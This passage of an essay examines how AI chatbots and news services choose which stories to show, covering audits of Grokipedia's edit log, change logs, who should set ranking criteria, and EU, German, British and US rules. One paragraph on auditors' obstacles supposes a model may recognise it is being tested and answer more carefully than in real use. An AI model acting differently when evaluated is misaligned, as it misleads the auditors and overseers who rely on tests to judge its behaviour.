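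Investigators first wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they suggested an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time, and it also got stuck. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. About 480 pages had archived copies from both before and after April 24, and none of their articles had changed. The whole system had stopped, so the stuck suggestions were not evidence that the model was avoiding sensitive subjects.

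They also found that the log had changed. Many edits marked as accepted in a copy saved by an earlier Tow Center for Digital Journalism study now appeared as rejected. A rewrite of Grokipedia in March had apparently moved the passages that the edits referred to, so the software relabeled the edits. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their contents. Without the saved copy, they could not have known that an acceptance rate calculated from the current log would be wrong.

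### What gets in an auditor's way

Companies can change their chatbots without notice. If a chatbot reports on a famine on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, the company may have changed the model, the prompt or the search system, or other news may have displaced the story. As a control, it can help to have the chatbot rank the same old articles every day. If the ranking suddenly changes, the day's news can't be the reason.

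Terms of use are a more practical problem, because many companies forbid automated queries or multiple accounts, and an audit may need both. Researchers often use the programming interface that companies sell to developers, but this may not behave like the app. Pan and Xu warn of this difference. When they tried the consumer versions by hand, some services ended whole conversations after a sensitive question, and Ernie Bot erased the conversation from the user's history. They couldn't record either behavior in their main test, which used the programming interface.

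New test accounts also make poor substitutes for people because they have no history. A chatbot that has talked to someone for two years may have learned that they skip foreign news. Volunteers could share the briefings they actually receive, but real people differ in far more than one trait, which would make it hard to tell why their briefings differ.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. A request to choose among 20 invented missing people doesn't look much like ordinary use, and a model could answer it more carefully than a real request. Once a test is published, its questions can also end up in training data, or a company can correct those particular answers. Pan and Xu published all 145 of their questions and advise other researchers to update and expand them. Auditors can reduce the risk by using real events from the morning of the test and varying the wording, but the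 results are then harder to compare because the questions are not repeated exactly.

### A log that outsiders could check

A service can make an audit much easier by recording its own changes. The site bignews.day, which ranks stories by counting front pages, had published 448 dated changes to its methods by early December 2026. Since October 3, every score in its data has included the model name and rubric version used to produce it. If a kind of story suddenly scores higher, a researcher can check whether the cause was a new model or rubric rather than a change in the news.

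The log also records failures. No front pages were available for about four hours on October 5 because the computer went to sleep, so a story missing from those hours doesn't indicate an editorial choice. On November 20 the site stopped substituting Google News headlines for an outlet's front page when it couldn't read that page. Someone who had only the rankings could have mistaken either the gap or the correction for a shift in coverage. The site also uses the log to correct claims about its own accuracy. On October 12, for example, it lowered the reported result of an earlier test from 86.7 percent to about 73 percent.

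Another way to handle a change of model is to rescore the old material. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reports that the project, which looks for AI-written articles in the news, rescored both its collections when it moved to newer models in June. Rescoring keeps the whole series comparable but replaces the earlier scores, so anyone checking an old result needs a saved copy of those scores.

The maker of bignews.day writes the log and could leave changes out of it. An outsider could spot-check the site by applying the published method to archived front pages from one day and comparing the result with the site's ranking. Regular copies in a public web archive would show whether anyone had rewritten old entries. ChatGPT and Gemini would be harder to check this way, even with a similar log, because an outsider can't collect the pages that their search systems found for each user.

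## Who should set the criteria, and who checks them?

A public change log lets outsiders check whether a service follows its own criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria are sensible or who had the right to choose them. Editors, readers, companies and public bodies all have some claim to that right. Wikipedia's volunteers listed the fatal bus crash near Prenzlau, while News Minimalist scored it 1.8 out of 10. The crash is a good test of these claims because nobody disputes the facts.

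### Editors write the criteria

Professional editors could set the criteria and have a model apply them to far more stories than the editors can read. The European broadcasters' Public Service Algorithm works roughly like this. Readers know whom to complain to, and an owner can replace an editor who keeps getting it wrong. Editors also know their audience. An editor in Prenzlau could tell the model to put any fatal accident within 20 miles at the top, an editor in Lisbon could leave the same accident out, and both would be serving their readers.

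But American television editors have habitually neglected African disasters, and a model that faithfully applied such habits would repeat them thousands of times a day. Written criteria also miss things, as the Northwestern team's prompt missed concrete detail. Editors can fix such gaps by regularly reading the model's choices and revising the instructions, though this takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

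It is harder to say who should set the criteria for a general chatbot, because it doesn't serve a particular town or have a newsroom. If someone near Prenzlau and someone in Peru both ask ChatGPT for the news, it isn't obvious whose editors should decide what they hear.

### Readers choose their own

How much to weigh deaths against distance is a value judgment, and no expert has any special authority to make it for another adult. A service could let each reader set the weight:

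score = (1 − w) × significance to the world + w × closeness to the reader

The crash has a real score of 1.8 for significance and an invented score of 9 for closeness to a reader in Prenzlau. An imaginary trade deal has 6.4 for significance and 2 for closeness. The trade deal ranks above the crash when w is 0.39, but the crash overtakes it when w is 0.40. So the reader has a say, but nobody moving a slider could guess that the front page changes between those two values.

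Many people will also never move the slider, so whoever picks the starting value decides for them. And readers can't ask for a kind of event they have never heard of. If everyone in a town sets closeness to zero, they may all miss news of a decision about the town's flood defenses.

A more practical version is to let people choose a curator instead of a number. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds built by other people. A reader could use a public broadcaster's criteria for world news and a neighbor's for local news. Readers would again have someone to hold accountable, but they would still need a way to see what each curator leaves out.

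### Companies decide and compete

Vadim didn't need permission to start News Minimalist, nor did the developers of Actually Relevant and bignews.day, and no official has to approve their front pages. The three services define significance differently. A reader who thinks any fatal crash belongs in the news can switch from News Minimalist to another service, and a bad definition harms only the people who use it.

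The argument works well for small services that explain their methods. It works less well for the largest chatbots, because customers won't switch services over a bad choice they don't notice, such as a briefing that omits the crash. Rival services may also differ less than they appear to if their models share preferences. And companies have their own interests, as the instruction in Grok's prompt to protect Musk and Trump suggested. Competition over news judgment therefore depends on services disclosing their methods.

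### Public bodies require variety

A wide range of news sources benefits even people who read only one of them, because a scandal that one paper misses may turn up in another. Few customers would pay extra for that range, which is the best argument for a public rule. Europe already has such rules for older media. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that EU countries may take steps to make certain broadcast services prominent, and that people in the EU now have a legal claim to a plurality of editorially independent media.

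Under a rule like this, a public body could sensibly require a chatbot company to treat a newspaper in Brandenburg, the state around Prenzlau, on the same terms as a national one, so that a report of the crash has a chance of being found. But if it required the chatbot to mention the crash, an official would be choosing the news. Variety is also hard to define, because ten outlets from ten countries may all be running the same agency report about the American president.

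None of these arrangements settles where the crash should rank, and we shouldn't expect one to. But they can be combined: a company or newsroom can choose the criteria under its own name, readers can switch, and a public body can enforce rules on access and honesty without ranking events itself. European law has moved some way in that direction, but large gaps remain.

### The Digital Services Act

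Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) requires online platforms such as X to state in their terms the main criteria behind their recommendations and explain why some matter more than others. They don't have to list every criterion or reveal the weights, according to *DSA decoded # 10*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. X has published the weights in its feed's formula, which goes further than Article 27 requires.

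Stricter duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to media pluralism, civic debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and pay for an independent audit, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

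ChatGPT joined this group on August 31, 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to do so, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission classed it as a search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the number of designated services at 28. The duties start in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 OpenAI doesn't yet have to meet them.

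Because ChatGPT is classified as a search engine, OpenAI will have to study the chatbot's effects on media pluralism, but Article 27 won't require the company to tell users the main criteria by which ChatGPT picks their news. That article covers platforms but not search engines, as Freshfields notes.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), two specialists in technology law explain that the decision rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, though ChatGPT doesn't search the web in many conversations. They argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and that the chat function may count as a "related system". If the Commission decides that it doesn't, the rules could apply to a news briefing only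 when ChatGPT searches the web to produce it.

### Who gets to look inside?

Article 40 addresses the auditor's main problem, lack of access to a company's records. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a ranking system works and how the company tested it. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data, such as which articles a search found and which the answer used, to study systemic risks. The company can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this process to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by keeping readers away from news sites.

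Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that anyone can see on a service. This right is useful for X, where posts are public, but will probably be less useful for ChatGPT, since only the user sees a private answer.

Under the DSA text published by the Council of the EU (2022), companies have up to three months after receiving an audit report to publish it with their risk assessment, and they may remove confidential parts. If OpenAI's first audit takes the full year, the public may not be able to read either document until spring 2028.

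### Labels for AI text

The EU's AI Act instead addresses whether readers know that a machine wrote something. Since August 2, 2026, organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it. They don't need the label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

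In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) said that review requires somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a check by a second AI system isn't enough. For example, a newspaper that posts an AI summary of a report on a town council's decision must label the summary or have an editor review it this way.

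This rule doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because the Commission doesn't regard it as published. The user should know it comes from an AI anyway. The larger gap is that the rule covers the text of articles but not how they are selected. If journalists wrote every article on a site and a model chose which ones anyone saw, the site would need no label under this rule.

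The European Media Freedom Act, which the Commission's guidelines cite, defines editorial responsibility largely as actual control over the choice and arrangement of programs or press publications. A newspaper that leaves its front page to a model may find it hard to say who has that control.

### The Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* (2024), gives news organizations some protection on very large platforms. They can declare themselves independent media, which includes stating that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A platform must then give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply before it suspends or hides their content for breaking its terms. The Luxembourg regulator ALIA stresses in *European Media Freedom Act* that platforms can still remove the content afterward.

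This does little for a story that a model simply scores low. A report of the Prenzlau crash that comes 400th in a feed hasn't broken the platform's terms, so the platform owes the newspaper no explanation. The article covers platforms but not search engines, which apparently leaves out ChatGPT's search. informitv reports that a separate right to change the settings of devices and menus that control access to broadcast programs applies only from May 8, 2027.

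### German rules for intermediaries

Germany's states have a joint media treaty with its own transparency and non-discrimination rules for "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism (official text in REVOSax, Saxony's database of laws). Intermediaries must publish the central criteria they use to select and present content, including how they weight them, and explain in plain language how their algorithms work. Those with great influence over the visibility of journalism may not systematically depart from those criteria for or against an outlet without a good reason.

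On paper, this is closer than the DSA to what a reader of rankings needs, but it is hard to enforce. The association of state media regulators, die medienanstalten, notes that EU law allows countries only narrow departures from the principle that a company answers to the country where it is based, and many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland. The regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) asked for an explicit power of its own to investigate discrimination and a duty on intermediaries to help establish the facts.

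Chatbots fit the treaty poorly because its definition covers services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single product, and a chatbot that blends five reports into one answer arguably does combine them. The regulators commissioned a legal opinion on AI in search engines, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026). The states are also reforming the treaty, partly to protect diversity of opinion (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*). In August, Berlin's government still expected that the draft might need adjusting (Senat von Berlin, 2026). The draft would also regulate how the media authorities use AI tools in their supervisory work.

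### Britain and Google

The British approach comes from competition law. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed two sets of rules on Google's search business that affect news. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI, and must not demote them in search results for using it. This deals with the BBC's dilemma over AI Overviews.

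The other set takes effect on December 17. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria to rank unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has another deal with it. It must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers could respond to. If at least 50 publishers report on the effects of a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

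"Objective" here means treating publishers alike, not covering a wide range of events. Google could meet that standard by ranking every story by the number of people affected, and the Prenzlau crash would still rank below stories that affect more people. The notice also leaves out rival chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Google (2026) responded to the proposals by saying that its systems already show the most relevant, highest-quality results and don't favor its own products. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), an American research center, criticized the proposed rules for not addressing the causes of Google's market power. If people have no good alternative to Google, one company still decides how their results are ranked, even if it ranks them more fairly.

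### Selection as speech in the United States

American law starts from the rights of whoever does the selecting. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social networks from suppressing certain posts and users. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

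Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained to the lower courts that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards in a feed like Facebook's, much as a newspaper does when it chooses opinion pieces. She drew on a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A state may not override such editorial choices merely because it wants a better balance of views. A law that required American news feeds to carry a fixed mix of outlets would therefore probably fail.

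A chatbot's choices are less certain to have the same protection. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to what users do. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what is hateful. An instruction to pick "the most important stories" raises the same doubt. A company has a stronger case that the selection expresses its own judgment if it has written detailed criteria than if it relies on whatever the model learned.

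Disclosure laws are more likely to survive in court than balance laws, but they have limits too. The Florida and Texas laws required platforms to explain individual removals, and the Court told judges to consider whether that would unduly burden the platforms' expression. Publishing a summary of criteria would be much less burdensome than giving a reason for each of 30,000 rejected articles.

### What companies and newsrooms promise

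Some companies have adopted rules without being legally required to. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, forbids them to steer users toward an agenda. Its 2025 versions count "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to be even-handed on political questions and give balanced information where people disagree. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

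Both documents concern viewpoints more than events. A model could treat every party fairly and still leave out the crash, or lead with it. The companies' tests have the same focus. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, but the evaluation excluded web search, where much of the news is selected.

Newsroom policies mostly deal with writing. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material. The *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*, which Reporters Without Borders and partner organizations published the same year, does cover selection. Under the charter, recommendation systems should promote diverse perspectives, and readers should be able to turn those systems off. Both kinds of policy depend on the newsroom to enforce them.

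IPPR proposes a standard "nutrition label" for AI news that would let people see where answers come from and how they're shaped. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* reports OpenAI's reply that its products already highlight sources and link to publishers. Links show which sources a tool used, but not that it had no access to the BBC or that its developer paid the *Guardian*. This omission matters most for small outlets, which the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* warns could become nearly invisible.

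IPPR also wants public money for an AI news service led by the BBC. This would add a competitor with public-service criteria instead of telling private companies how to rank news, so it would avoid some of the problems with plurality rules. The service would still need protection from the government that funds it, and it could make the BBC's idea of importance even more dominant.

### Objections to publishing the criteria

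People who know the criteria can write to fit them. If a service rewards impact, press officers will promise impact. This does less harm when fitting the criterion improves the article, as adding links to original documents does, than when it only means adding a word like "historic".

Keeping the criteria secret gives less protection against manipulation than it seems to. Political campaigns and marketing companies already test chatbots to learn what gets a mention, and they can afford thousands of queries. Secrecy mainly keeps the criteria from ordinary readers, who can't afford that testing. A service can publish what it values and keep the details of its spam filters private.

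A second difficulty is that people can't write down what a model has learned if they haven't noticed it. Nothing in the prompt "Rank these posts" indicated that three models would strongly prefer news. The CMA's notice has the same problem, because it requires Google to announce a change that may significantly shift rankings if the change is one "which Google can explain". If Google retrains a model and local papers fall in the rankings for reasons nobody at the company understands, the notice apparently requires no warning unless publishers could do something about it. Measuring what the model selects would help, because it doesn't depend on an explanation.

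Disclosure can also fail because nobody reads it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, doubted that Article 27 would help people if companies buried the information in their terms of service. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the new transparency rules matter most because they inform oversight bodies, which can see risks across a whole service. Both points seem right, since readers want to know why a particular story is missing and regulators need to know whether the same kind of story is missing for millions of people.

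The most serious objection to a regulator is that a government that can question how a service ranks news can also pressure it. State rules may partly explain the Chinese models' evasive answers. This kind of pressure can occur in democracies too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Even a company that wins such a dispute may decide it is safest for its chatbot never to rank presidents.

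This is a good reason to limit what officials can demand, but not to leave companies unchecked. A regulator can require a company to follow its published criteria without approving the criteria. The Media Freedom Act is a partial model. It requires national measures that affect the media to be proportionate and reasoned, and it lets news organizations appeal to an independent body. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW wants the German principle that media must keep their distance from the state to apply to intermediaries too. Giving data to independent researchers also helps, because they can check findings and challenge a minister who misuses them.

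### What a useful disclosure would contain

A service that ranks the world's news could fit most of the necessary information on one page and in a searchable archive. The middle column shows what someone would learn from each item if they wanted to know why the Prenzlau crash was missing.

| Item | What it would show about the crash | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, with approximate weights | The service ranks by effect on humanity and ignores distance | Everyone |
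| Sources searched, blocked and paid for | Whether it could read any newspaper in Brandenburg | Everyone |
| Rejected events, with scores and the cutoff | The crash scored 1.8 and needed 5.5 | Everyone |
| Model, prompt and dated changes | Whether a recent update lowered the scores of accidents | Everyone |
| Results of standard tests | How the score changes if the same crash happens in Ohio or Bihar | Everyone |
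| Full logs of searches and decisions | Whether the search missed the report or the model dropped it | Auditors and vetted researchers |
| A responsible person | Who handles a complaint about the choice | Everyone |

The list of rejected events is the most unusual item and probably the most useful, because it is the only one that lets readers discover an omission they didn't already suspect. It can't include events the search never found, so the list of sources has to go with it. A service that scores tens of thousands of articles a day already has most of this information in a database.

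A list of the stories ChatGPT left out of a personal briefing could reveal the user's illness or politics, so only the user should see it. OpenAI could instead publish totals across users, such as how often briefings in each country included local news.

The test results need an outside check, since a company could run twenty tests and publish only the three with the best results. An independent body could choose the tests, keep some of the cases secret until after the run, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It could check whether a service that promises to ignore distance gives the same score to otherwise identical bus crashes in Brandenburg and Bihar, without having to decide how much a bus crash matters.
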